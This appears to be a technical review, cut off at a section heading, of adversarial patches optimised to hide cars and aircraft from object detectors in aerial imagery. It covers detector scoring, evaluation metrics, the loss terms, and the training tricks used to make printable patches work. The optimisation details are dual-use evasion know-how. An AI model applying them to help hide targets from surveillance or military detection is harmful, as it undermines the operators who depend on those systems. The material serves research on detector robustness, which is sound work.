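# Adversarial patches that hide vehicles and aircraft from detectors in drone and aerial imagery

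## Finding vehicles and aircraft from above, and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a neural network err wherever the pattern appears in an image. Placed on the roof of a car or on the tarmac beside an aircraft, it can make detection software miss the car or aircraft. A person looking at the same photograph can still easily see the vehicle and the brightly colored patch.

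When they wrote *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier attack meant to keep objects in aerial images from being detected. They tested theirs digitally, by pasting the patch into image files. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested paper patches in Adelaide, on and around real cars with a camera overhead. Physical tests remain few. In both kinds of test, the patch acts on one number that the software computes while turning an aerial image into a list of cars.

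### From an aerial image to a list of boxes

An object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "plane" or "small vehicle", and a score. Overhead images are far too big for a detector to process whole. Ding, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Object Detection in Aerial Images*, worked with frames from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-2 that usually measure 29,200 by 27,620 pixels. Graphics processors lack the memory for frames that size, and shrinking them would blur away the small objects the detector is meant to find. So they cut each frame into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that overlap by 200 pixels, so that a vehicle on the edge of one tile lies whole inside the next. The detector processes each tile, and the software then moves the boxes back to their places in the full frame.

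Within a tile, the network computes scores for a fixed set of candidate boxes spread over the whole area, including empty grass. The early patch studies attacked detectors from a family called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes one version, YOLOv2, which reduces its input to a grid 32 times coarser and makes five predictions in each grid cell. Each prediction consists of the position of the box's centre, its width and height, an objectness score and one score for each class. A tile of 416 by 416 pixels gives 13 by 13 cells and so 845 candidate boxes, nearly all of which contain nothing of interest.

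The objectness score is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a box contains any object at all. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, who introduced the design, trained the network to fold two things into it, the probability that there is an object and the fit of the box around it. The score for a class then comes from a multiplication:

$$\text{class score}_i = \Pr(\text{class}_i \mid \text{object}) \times \text{objectness}$$

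The detector multiplies each of a box's class scores by its objectness, so pushing objectness toward zero keeps the box from being detected as a car, truck or van. This makes objectness a natural target for an attacker who wants to hide a vehicle rather than have it misclassified.

The software then removes candidate boxes in two steps. First, it discards every box whose score is below the detection threshold, which Du and colleagues set at 0.5 and Adhikari and colleagues at 0.4. An object with no remaining box counts as missed. Several boxes often remain on the same aircraft, so the second step, called non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided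 by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes 20 pixels square, one shifted five pixels sideways, share 300 pixels and cover 500, so their IoU is 0.6. With a limit of 0.4, as in the Adelaide work, the box with the lower score is deleted.

This last step is harder in overhead images because vehicles can point in any direction. Upright boxes around a row of diagonally parked trucks overlap so much that suppression removes the boxes of real trucks as duplicates. Ding and colleagues therefore label objects with oriented boxes, which rotate to match the object.

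YOLO is called a one-stage detector because it does its scoring in a single pass through one network. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the standard two-stage design, starts with a region proposal network. This network slides over the image's features and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes as object or background. A typical image has about 2,400 positions, which makes some 21,600 boxes. Typically 300 of these, according to *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016), go on to the second stage, which assigns each a class and adjusts the box. The two-stage design is slower. Ren and colleagues reported 5 images per second with their deepest network, while Redmon and colleagues reported 45 with YOLO.

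A patch can hide a car from YOLO by lowering its objectness score enough. In Faster R-CNN, a car whose first-stage score has dropped may still be selected for the second stage, where it gets a new score that may be high. Newer detectors have changed a great deal internally but keep the same basic structure. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still presents YOLO as one pass followed by non-maximum suppression.

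### Ground sample distance and the datasets

The number of pixels a vehicle spans depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one image pixel covers. A car 4.5 metres long spans 30 pixels at 15 centimetres per pixel, 15 at 30 centimetres, and fewer than six at 81 centimetres, the figure for the Gaofen-2 frames. At the same three scales, a patch one metre across spans about seven pixels, three pixels and just over one. Authors use "resolution" for both ground sample distance and an image's pixel count. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) uses both senses in one paragraph, describing image chips of "512 × 512 resolution" and a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel. Readers need the ground sample distance, not the pixel count, to work out how much of a patch's pattern can reach the network.

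Four public collections of labelled overhead images recur in the patch literature, and they differ in exactly this respect.

| Dataset | Taken from | Ground covered by one pixel | Labelled objects | Form of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COWC | aircraft | 15 cm | about 32,700 cars | point at the car's centre |
| DOTA, version 2.0 | satellites, aircraft, Google Earth | 10 cm to 4.5 m | 1,793,658 in 18 categories | oriented box |
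| xView | WorldView-3 satellites | 30 cm | about 1 million in 60 classes | upright box |
| VisDrone | drones | varies with altitude | 353,550 in the training images | upright box |

COWC (Cars Overhead with Context) is a dataset that Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory from pictures of six places in North America, Germany and New Zealand. They described it in *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (2016). The Adelaide team trained its car detector on COWC, and the dataset is still in use. *Estimating the Impact of COVID-19 on Travel Demand in Houston Area* (2026) describes a car counter trained on it, but mistakenly calls it satellite imagery.

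Most of the aircraft in these studies come from DOTA. *DOTA* (2017) introduced the first release, which held 2,806 images and 188,282 objects, and the TNO team hid its planes in images of that generation. In the larger version 2.0, 77% of the objects are only 10 to 50 pixels high. Only 30% of its images have a recorded ground sample distance, so researchers who paste patches into DOTA often cannot say how big the patches would be in metres.

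Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, covered more than 1,400 square kilometres from a single type of satellite, at a fixed 30 centimetres. At that distance a three-metre object is ten pixels long. VisDrone lies at the other end. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, chose it because altitude, viewing angle and light all vary from picture to picture; half of its boxes measure 34 pixels or less. (The comparison table in Ding and colleagues gives VisDrone only 54,200 objects. Van Etten's count, from the files he trained on, is the safer one.)

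A detector's performance depends on the scale of its training images. *Empirical Evaluation* predicts that a model trained on xView will do well from very high altitudes and probably badly at closer range. A patch result on one of these collections therefore applies, at least initially, to one range of ground sample distances.

### What a patch does, and whom it misleads

An adversarial patch changes the picture but leaves the detector's weights fixed. It can remove the box around a whole aircraft while covering only a small part of it, or none of it, because each score depends on a large area of the picture. Redmon and colleagues write that YOLO predicts each box using features from the entire image. In the region proposal network of Ren and colleagues, each objectness score draws on a window 171 or 228 pixels wide, depending on the underlying network. At 15 centimetres per pixel, 171 pixels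 is about 26 metres of ground. Anything inside that window can affect the score, so researchers have tried both ON patches, which lie on the target, and OFF patches, which lie beside or around it.

Adversarial patches are meant to deceive the software that screens aerial images. Drones and satellites collect more pictures than people can look through. In the arrangement that Adhikari and colleagues describe, a detector screens the footage and passes its detections to a human operator, who confirms or rejects each one. The operator can catch false alarms this way, but not misses. If the detector misses an aircraft, the operator never gets the image, even though they would have recognised the aircraft at a glance.

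A patch therefore differs from a camouflage net, which is meant to fool the human eye. A net has to cover most of the object, which is slow and awkward for something as large as an aircraft, and the outline may still show. A patch can be small and conspicuous because no person is expected to be looking. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) had already made this argument for image recognition in general, noting that many systems run without a human checking every input, so an attacker need not be subtle. But if an analyst goes through the raw images, or a second program looks for patches, a conspicuous patch shows where the object is.

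### Where the idea came from

Earlier attacks had mostly changed every pixel of an image too slightly to notice, which doesn't help someone who can alter the scene but has no access to the image file. Brown and colleagues, at Google, began work on patches by confining the change to one conspicuous sticker, without limiting how strongly it altered the pixels. They attacked classifiers, networks that give a whole photograph a single label. One network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was beside the banana. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) applied patches to satellite images, again against classifiers and only in image files. Because satellites return to the same place, the researchers wanted one patch to work across several pictures of a site in different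 conditions. They used each picture's ground sample distance to paste the patch in at the right size. Thys and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium, attacked a detector, YOLOv2. A cardboard square of about 40 centimetres, held in front of the body, hid people from it in image files and in front of a real camera. Both the TNO aircraft study and the Adelaide car trials adapted the Leuven method.

These studies differ in how much the attacker knows. An attack is white-box when the attacker has every detail of the network, including its weights, and black-box when the attacker must guess or probe. Brown and colleagues tested white-box patches on the same networks they had used to optimise them. For the black-box test, they optimised a patch on four networks and tried it on a fifth. The effect of a patch on a network it was not made for is called transfer.

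Du and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker for two reasons. First, the operator may be running an open-source detector, or the attacker may obtain the system and reverse-engineer it. Second, a defender should want to know the worst case. Both reasons are fair, but they justify white-box tests only as a measure of the worst case. Adhikari and colleagues concede that someone on an airfield looking up at a drone normally won't know which detector will process the footage. White-box results are little help in estimating that person's chances of avoiding detection.

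### Measuring the effect

Detector scores depend on which detections count as correct. The usual rule, which Van Etten applies, requires the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. This rule is harsh on small objects. A predicted box ten pixels square that is the right size but three pixels too far right and three too low has an IoU of only 0.32, so it counts as wrong.

With TP for correct detections (true positives), FP for false alarms and FN for missed objects:

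$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Suppose an airfield holds 100 aircraft and the detector draws 90 boxes, 81 of them correct. Precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is 0.90, and recall, the share of aircraft detected, is 0.81. A hiding patch is meant to lower recall. Some authors, including Van Etten, combine the two measures in the F1 score, $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, which is 0.85 here.

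Both values depend on the threshold. Lower it and recall rises, usually at the cost of more false alarms. To get one number for all thresholds, researchers plot precision $p$ against recall $r$ and take the area under the curve, the average precision:

$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. AP depends only on the order of the scores. If a patch lowers every aircraft's score from 0.90 to 0.30 while all false alarms score below 0.20, the aircraft still rank above the false alarms and AP does not change, but a detection threshold of 0.5 would now miss every aircraft. A large fall in AP therefore means that objects have dropped in rank to among the false alarms or are missing from the list of detections.

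Overhead detectors make many errors even on clean images. The one in Adelaide had an mAP of 0.50, and Van Etten's had an F1 of 0.72 for cars and 0.43 for trucks. To separate the patch's effect from the detector's own errors, Thys and colleagues, the TNO team and the Adelaide team all treated the detector's output on clean images as the truth. Clean recall is therefore 100% by construction, and a recall of 26% with a patch means 26% of the objects the detector had found without one. The objects it found without a patch may be far fewer than all the objects in the image.

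Du and colleagues wanted a measure of the patch's direct effect on objectness, and proposed three. For digital tests there is the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). They run the detector on the clean images and keep the cars that score at least 0.5. Then they paste in the patch, run the detector again with the threshold close to zero, and match each car with the highest-scoring box that still overlaps its old one sufficiently. With $s_k$ for the score of car $k$ before, $\tilde{s}_k$ for its score after, and $n$ cars in all:

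$$AORR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_k-\tilde{s}_k}{s_k}$$

A larger percentage reduction in a car's detection score means a stronger attack, but the detector may still report the car. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the reduction is 0.35/0.90, or 39%, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the car. If it falls to 0.45, the reduction is 50% and the detector misses the car, though it would still report it at a threshold of 0.4. In general, a car that starts at score $s$ goes undetected at threshold $\tau$ once the reduction exceeds $1-\tau/s$. For a threshold of 0.5, that is 44% for a car that starts at 0.90 and 17% for one that starts at 0.60.

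Averaging across cars obscures this further. If two cars start at 0.90 and both fall to 0.45, AORR is 50% and the detector misses both. If one falls to 0.05 and the other to 0.85, AORR is still 50%, but the detector finds the second car.

Physical tests need a different calculation, because nobody can photograph the same instant with and without the patch. Du and colleagues filmed each car in two separate videos and compared the averages. With $\bar{s}_{\text{patch}}$ for the car's mean score over all frames of the video with the patch, and $\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}$ for its mean score over the video without it, the objectness score ratio (OSR) is

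$$OSR = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{patch}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A lower OSR means a stronger attack. For example, at an OSR of 0.25 the car kept a quarter of its score on average. AORR runs in the opposite direction, with higher values for stronger attacks, which is easy to miss when comparing the digital and physical results of one paper.

The third measure brings the threshold back in. The normalised detection rate (NDR) is the share of frames in which the detector finds the car with the patch, divided by the same share without it:

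$$NDR_\tau = \frac{a_\tau / A}{b_\tau / B}$$

Here the car scores at least $\tau$ in $a_\tau$ of the $A$ frames with the patch, and in $b_\tau$ of the $B$ frames without it. OSR and NDR can differ. Suppose a car scores 0.90 in every frame without a patch. If a patch holds the score at a steady 0.45, OSR is 0.5 and, at a threshold of 0.5, NDR is 0. If the score is instead 0.90 in half the frames and 0 in the other half, OSR is still 0.5 but NDR is also 0.5. The second outcome is much worse for an attacker, because the car is still detected in half the frames. Du and colleagues filmed at 25 frames per second, and at that rate even an NDR of 0.1 can leave two or three detections every second, any one of which might be enough to bring the car to an analyst's attention.

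### Why a random-noise control is necessary

Covering part of a car with any object, even a plain blanket, would lower a detector's confidence somewhat. A drop in confidence after adding a patch could therefore come from the optimised pattern or simply from covering part of the car. To separate these effects, researchers can compare the patch with a control of the same size, in the same position, filled with random colours.

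When Thys and colleagues tested patches on people, random noise lowered recall from 100% to 87% and their best optimised patch lowered it to 26%, so most of the drop came from the optimised pattern. The evidence is less clear for cars seen from above. In the digital tests in Adelaide, random patterns gave an average objectness reduction rate (AORR) of between 0.22 and 0.51, depending on the scene, the position of the patch and whether the team added simulated weather. At the top of that range, a random pattern on the roof removed about as much objectness, on average, as it takes to push a car under the 0.5 threshold. Without a random-pattern control, a reduction of that size would not show that an adversarial pattern works any better than a random one.

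The value of 0.22 came from strips laid around the car without covering any of it, so the control measures more than the effect of covering the car. Unfamiliar shapes next to a vehicle also lower its score, presumably because the network has learned what cars usually stand on.

Noise is not a perfect control either. Random colours average out to grey, as Adhikari and colleagues note of their own noise patches, and from high enough up they blur together in the image. Optimised patches tend to be bright and blotchy, with shapes large enough to survive some blurring. When such a patch beats noise, part of the margin may come from strong colour and coarse shapes that any vivid picture would have. Brown and colleagues used a stricter control, comparing their toaster sticker with a photograph of a real toaster.

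## How a patch is optimised to suppress a detection

An adversarial patch starts out as random colours. A program pastes it into one aerial image after another, runs the detector on each, and adjusts the colours slightly each time to lower the detector's scores. Adhikari and colleagues made 200 passes through about 2,200 training images, which took roughly 30 hours per patch on one graphics card. The aerial studies adapted this procedure from Thys and colleagues, changing how the program pastes the patch and which scores it lowers.

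### One round of the loop

The program needs to know where the targets are. Adhikari and colleagues used the hand-labelled boxes in DOTA. Du and colleagues trained on 780 photographs of a side street, taken from a height of 40 metres, and 500 of a car park, taken from a drone at 60 metres. They located the cars by running the car detector itself on these photographs and deleting the false alarms by hand. Cars that the detector missed therefore never got a patch, which makes sense if the aim is to hide the cars it finds.

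Each round begins with the program pasting the current patch onto every marked target in a small batch of images. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, describe this step with a mask $M$, a grid of numbers that is 1 wherever the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. With $x$ for the photograph, $P$ for the patch and $T$ for a random change of size, angle and colour, the pasted image is

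$$x^* = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot T(P)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the patch replaces the photograph completely.

The detector then processes the patched image as usual. YOLOv3, which Du and colleagues attacked, outputs three grids at different resolutions, with three candidate boxes in every cell and an objectness score for each box. The program uses these scores to calculate the loss, a single number that is high when the attack is failing.

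When engineers train a detector, they use the loss to adjust the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed. The program works out how fast the loss would change if each pixel of the patch became slightly brighter or darker in each colour, and these rates of change together are the gradient. To get them it applies the chain rule backwards, from the loss through the layers of the detector to the pasted image, and from there through $T$ to the patch. Then it moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

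$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\nabla_P L$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gradient there is 2. More red would raise the loss, so a step size of 0.01 lowers the red value to 0.58. Lian and colleagues' printed algorithm adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which is presumably a mistake because it would raise the loss they want to minimise. The aerial studies use Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel to its recent gradients.

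The same patch is on every target in the batch, so the gradient for each of its pixels adds up the effects of all the copies. If more blue in one corner lowers the score of one aircraft and raises the score of another, the two effects cancel. Changes accumulate only if they lower the scores of many targets, which is why a single pattern worked for different types of plane in the study by Adhikari and colleagues.

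Computing the gradient requires the detector's weights, so the loop is a white-box attack. Thys and colleagues point out that computing the gradient also requires a formula for every step between the patch and the loss. Real printers and cameras have no such formula, so the loop has to simulate their effects on the patch instead.

### The three terms of the loss

Du and colleagues minimise this loss for each image:

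$$L(P) = \max(S) + \delta\cdot NPS(P) + \gamma\cdot TV(P), \qquad \delta = 0.01,\ \gamma = 2.5$$

$S$ is the set of objectness scores that the detector gives for the image with the patch pasted in. Its maximum is the score of the most confident box, and once that falls below the detection threshold, the detector reports nothing in the image. The other two terms depend only on the patch and are included because it has to be printed and photographed.

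NPS is the non-printability score. A screen can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and a patch that relied on them would come out of the printer as a different pattern. With $\mathbf{p}_{u,v}$ for the colour of the pixel at position $(u,v)$ and $C$ for a list of printable colours, the score is

$$NPS(P) = \sum_{u,v}\ \min_{\mathbf{c}\in C}\ \lVert \mathbf{p}_{u,v}-\mathbf{c}\rVert_2$$

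For each pixel, the program measures the distance to the nearest colour on a list of printable colours, then adds up these distances. If a pixel is a bright red of (0.90, 0.10, 0.10) and the nearest colour on the list is (0.75, 0.15, 0.15), the pixel contributes about 0.17. A pixel whose colour is on the list contributes nothing.

Total variation, TV, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For each pixel, and for each colour channel (red, green or blue), let $a$ be the difference in value from the next pixel in the row and $b$ the difference from the next pixel in the column. The sum runs over all pixels and all three channels:

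$$TV(P) = \sum \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

A pixel with a value of 0.8, next to neighbours of 0.5 and 0.4, contributes $\sqrt{0.09+0.16} = 0.5$ to the total variation term. Pixels in an area of a single colour contribute zero, so the term pushes the patch toward smooth areas of colour instead of speckle. The usual reason for including it, given in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* and by Lian and colleagues, is that cameras have trouble capturing abrupt differences between adjacent pixels.

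At aerial range, any patch detail finer than an image pixel averages out. The roof patch in Adelaide had 200 by 160 pixels and was printed at A0 size, 1,189 by 841 millimetres, so each patch pixel was five or six millimetres wide. In images at 15 centimetres per pixel, like those used to train the car detector, the whole patch spans about eight pixels by six, and each image pixel averages some 700 patch pixels.

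The printed formulas for the two weighted penalties add up contributions from the whole patch, but the programs presumably divide both sums by the size of the patch. For the roof patch, TV has 96,000 terms. If those terms averaged only 0.1, the weighted penalty without the division would be 24,000, while the objectness score can never exceed 1, so the optimisation would do nothing but smooth the patch. With the division, the same patch has a penalty of 0.25, which is comparable to an objectness score. A patch of pure noise, with an average term of about 0.5, then has a penalty of about 1.3, so the early rounds must largely smooth out the random starting pattern.

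The printability term has far less influence. With each colour channel scaled from 0 to 1, the maximum distance between two colours is $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, so a weight of 0.01 limits the average penalty to 0.017. The term can decide between two equally effective colours, but an unprintable colour that lowers objectness by 0.05 will stay in the patch. Lian and colleagues use the same two weights, which they took from the work on hiding people.

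Some attackers add a term to make the patch less conspicuous. According to *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), a common choice is the distance between the patch and a natural image. Adhikari and colleagues instead penalised colourfulness, with a formula that other researchers had fitted to people's ratings of images:

$$\text{colourfulness} = \sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2} + 0.3\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}$$

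The formula uses two colour differences for every pixel, red minus green, and blue subtracted from the average of red and green. The averages of these differences over the whole patch are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$. Grey has equal red, green and blue, so a grey patch scores zero. A solid pure red patch scores 0.34, and one that is half pure red and half pure green scores 1.15, so a mixture of strong colours receives a much larger penalty than one strong colour. The penalty was meant to make the patch harder for people and defence software to spot, but it also weakened the attack.

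### Which scores to push down

An attacker can lower a box's objectness or its class score, and Thys and colleagues tried both on people. Minimising objectness worked best, cutting recall to 26%. Minimising the product of the two scores cut it to 39%, and minimising the "person" score alone cut it only to 78%, not much better than random noise. The patches that lowered the class score tended to raise the score of another class. One came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. The aerial studies therefore minimise objectness.

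They differ on whose objectness. With the maximum, only the highest-scoring box in each image affects the gradient. In a picture with ten parked aircraft, the program learns from one of them per round and ignores the other nine. The highest-scoring box may even belong to something without a patch, such as a false alarm, and then the gradient contains little useful information about hiding aircraft. Lian and colleagues replaced the maximum with the mean objectness of all $n$ objects that the detector still reports after non-maximum suppression:

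$$L_{obj} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(\text{obj})$$

Every detected aircraft now contributes to each update. Lian and colleagues credit this change for attacks that were stronger in most of their comparisons and faster to optimise. They support the speed claim with snapshots taken every 200 iterations, in which their patches reach their final appearance earlier than those made with the older loss, but they don't report how many iterations this saves.

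Minimising the mean score also has a drawback. Lian and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.4 in training, so an aircraft whose score drops to 0.39 leaves the average, and the optimisation stops lowering its score. Minimising the maximum instead continues to lower the top score, however low it already is. A patch trained on the mean may therefore leave many aircraft just under 0.4, where a detector with a lower threshold would find them. Recording the scores of the hidden aircraft would show whether this happens.

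Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, chose a broader target. They attacked YOLOv3 on everyday photographs, with a patch that could lie anywhere in the picture without touching the objects, and they maximised the loss that engineers minimise when they train a detector. That loss $J$ compares the detector's output with the true boxes $y$ and grows with missed objects, wrong classes and badly placed boxes. With $\theta$ for the detector's fixed weights, $h_\theta$ for the detector and $\alpha$ for the step size, the update is

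$$P \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(P + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_P\, J(h_\theta(x^*),y))\big)$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, depending on the sign of its gradient. Clipping then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

An earlier method, DPatch, did not clip pixel values, so its patches contained values that no image can hold. Lee and Kolter tested DPatch and their own method with and without clipping. The detector's mAP on clean photographs was 55.4%. Without clipping, DPatch lowered it to 9.2% and their own patch to 0.25%. With clipping, the figures were 39.6% and 13.8%, so DPatch lost most of its effect. Clipping does not account for all of the difference, because the unclipped patches sat in a fixed corner and the clipped ones appeared at random positions, sizes and angles.

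Maximising the training loss is better suited to breaking a detector than to hiding an object from it, because false alarms and misplaced boxes also raise the loss. Lee and Kolter found that their patch attracted most of the candidate boxes. In aerial imagery, a box drawn on the patch would lead the operator to the aircraft beside it.

*CBA* (2023) updates only the background pixels around an aircraft-shaped cut-out in the patch, to keep the attack off the aircraft. Its loss includes detections both inside and outside the patch. Because aircraft vary in shape and appear at different angles, the cut-out never fits a real one exactly, so part of the patch can still cover the aircraft.

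### Random changes to the patch during training

A patch optimised at one exact size, angle and brightness might fail as soon as any of them changed. So the program draws a new random transformation each time it pastes the patch and looks for the pattern with the lowest loss on average:

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\,\big[L(x, t(P))\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and transformations $t$. Averaging over transformations is called expectation over transformation. *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate patches, still describes it as common practice, along with the smoothness and printability terms.

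Du and colleagues varied the size of the patch around its true size in the scene and rotated it by up to 20 degrees in either direction. They also shifted its brightness by up to 0.1, multiplied its contrast by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and added noise of up to 0.1. If the contrast factor is applied before the brightness shift and noise are added, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. In some runs they applied simulated rain, snow and fog to the whole image. Lee and Kolter varied brightness much more widely, from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and also tilted the patch slightly in depth.

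The optimisation prepares the patch only for the changes it simulates. Thys and colleagues mention that blur and viewing angle alter a filmed patch, but neither they nor Du and colleagues include these in their random transformations. Omitting blur may do little harm, because shrinking the patch to fit the target removes fine detail much as blur would. Omitting viewing angle matters more when a drone films the scene from the side.

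The range of rotations used in training affects how the finished patch looks. Aerial images have no natural "up", so Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patches through the full 360 degrees, and the finished patterns consisted mostly of concentric circles. Rings look the same from every side, whereas a pattern that works only one way up is wrongly oriented in most of the training images. However, a pattern limited to rings has far fewer possible forms.

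In the Adelaide work, Du and colleagues meant the 20 degrees of rotation to cover errors in placing the patch on the car. When a drone flies over from a new direction, the car and patch turn together in the picture, often by much more than 20 degrees. Only training photographs taken from many directions would account for that.

### Drawing the patch at the right size

Aircraft in one set of images can differ greatly in size, and a patch with a fixed number of pixels would be a speck on an airliner and would bury a small jet. In AP-PA, the method of Lian and colleagues, the patch instead covers a fixed share $r$ of the area of the target's box. For a box $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, the side of the square patch is

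$$\text{side} = \sqrt{r\cdot w\cdot h}$$

The largest patch in the study by Adhikari and colleagues covered 0.04 of the target's box. On a target of 60 by 50 pixels, a patch with that share has an area of 0.04 × 3,000 = 120 pixels, so it is about 11 pixels wide. On a target half as long and half as wide, it would be five or six pixels wide. Lian and colleagues stored their patch as a grid of 50 by 50 pixels, after finding that 150 by 150 made little difference in most cases. Even the smaller grid loses detail when the program shrinks it to 11 pixels wide.

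For a patch beside the aircraft, Lian and colleagues keep the size rule and centre the patch directly above the box's centre, at a distance proportional to the box's height. In the example, that distance has to be at least 30.5 pixels (half the box's height plus half the patch's) to keep the patch clear of the box.

Scaling the patch with the area of the target's upright bounding box has a weakness because that area changes as the target turns. Many aircraft are roughly cross-shaped. A cross 50 pixels long and 50 wide has a box of 2,500 square pixels when it points up the image but only about half that when it points diagonally, so the patch becomes about 30% narrower. A car is closer to a rectangle, so its box and patch grow when it points diagonally.

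The more serious weakness is that the rule scales the patch to the aircraft's size in the image, while a printed patch has a fixed size in metres. Shrinking the patch is correct when the same aircraft appears smaller because the camera is higher, but the rule also shrinks it when the aircraft itself is smaller. A result obtained with this rule therefore describes a set of patches, each cut to fit its aircraft.

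Other studies scale the patch to match its physical size on the ground. Du and colleagues did this approximately. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* rescales the patch according to the recorded height of each image, for photographs that a small drone took from 25 to 120 metres. The patch is almost five times as wide in pixels at 25 metres as at 120 metres.

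### How smooth should the patch be?

For years, papers reused the same smoothness weight of 2.5. Woo and Lee (2026) varied it in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They trained patches in the Adelaide design, three strips around a car, with simulated weather, to attack a YOLOv3 detector trained on COWC. They measured the average objectness reduction rate (AORR) on images with the patches pasted in, testing with and without simulated weather.

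| Smoothness weight γ | AORR, ordinary test images | AORR, test images with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 37% |
| 1 | 81% | 71% |
| 2.5 | 79% | 72% |
| 4 | 76% | 69% |
| 5.5 | 73% | 67% |
| 20 | 54% | 56% |
| 40 | 47% | 53% |

Too much smoothing weakens the attack because it leaves the patch with almost no pattern. If the program averages the smoothing term over the patch, then at a weight of 40 an average difference of just 0.025 between neighbouring pixels adds as much to the loss as the highest possible objectness score. At that setting, Woo and Lee got strips of almost uniform colour.

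The result without the smoothness term is more surprising. The optimiser is then free to choose any pattern, including every one it found with the term, so the best possible patch is at least as good. Yet it reached just 33%, not far above the 21% of random strips. Woo and Lee say that such a patch lacks the regularity it needs to work outdoors, but that cannot explain a low score on pasted images. The search is a likelier cause. The strips are 25 pixels across and shrink to a few pixels in the image, so many patch pixels have little or no effect on the score in a given round and can keep their random starting colours. The smoothness term links each pixel to its neighbours and removes that noise. If this is right, the term helps the optimisation as well as the printing.

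The nearly uniform strips reduced objectness by 47%, more than twice as much as random noise did. Much of the effect of a strip beside a car may therefore not depend on an intricate pattern, and a plain strip in a well-chosen colour would be a stricter control than noise.

The results change little between weights of 1 and 5.5, so the inherited value was reasonable. Woo and Lee preferred 2.5 to 1 partly because it balanced attack strength and a natural look well. They held the printability weight fixed and note that the two terms may interact. The sweep is entirely digital and covers one detector and one patch layout, so it can't show which weight would work best for a printed patch.

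### Making the pasted patch look as if it belongs in the scene

Random changes in brightness and contrast prepare a patch for many conditions, but they aren't matched to the photograph the patch is pasted into. A brightened copy may land on a car in deep shade, or a pure white pixel may end up in a hazy image where nothing else is brighter than light grey, and no printed sheet could look like that there. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes*, argue that this mismatch misdirects the optimisation, because the program lowers the loss for a patch that will never appear in front of a camera.

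Chen and colleagues add a network between the patch and the detector that adjusts the colours of the pasted patch to the lighting and imaging conditions of the surrounding photograph, a task known as image harmonisation. They trained it on DOTA images without hand-made labels, using lookup tables that map one set of colours to another. Presumably the tables recolour part of an image and the network learns to undo the change, so the original image would serve as the correct answer. During the attack, the gradient passes back through this network to the patch, so the program optimises the pattern as it would appear in the scene.

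To test the method, they built six scenes in 3-D graphics software, where they could control the light and other conditions exactly. They rendered clean images, optimised patches on them, added the patches to the scenes as surface textures and rendered the scenes again. They attacked four detectors that draw oriented boxes, which are harder and more current targets than the YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 used in early studies. Re-rendering is a stricter test than pasting a patch onto an image, because the patch gets the same light and shadow as its surroundings. But it doesn't test the effect of printing, whose colour errors were one reason for the extra terms in the loss.

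## Patch size, number and position in tests on aerial datasets

Researchers choose the size, number and position of patches before the optimisation loop finds their colours. Adhikari and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, compared five such layouts on aircraft. Later studies tried other sizes and positions on newer detectors, and their results differ from TNO's on one point of practical importance, whether a patch can work when placed beside the aircraft.

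### Five layouts on one detector

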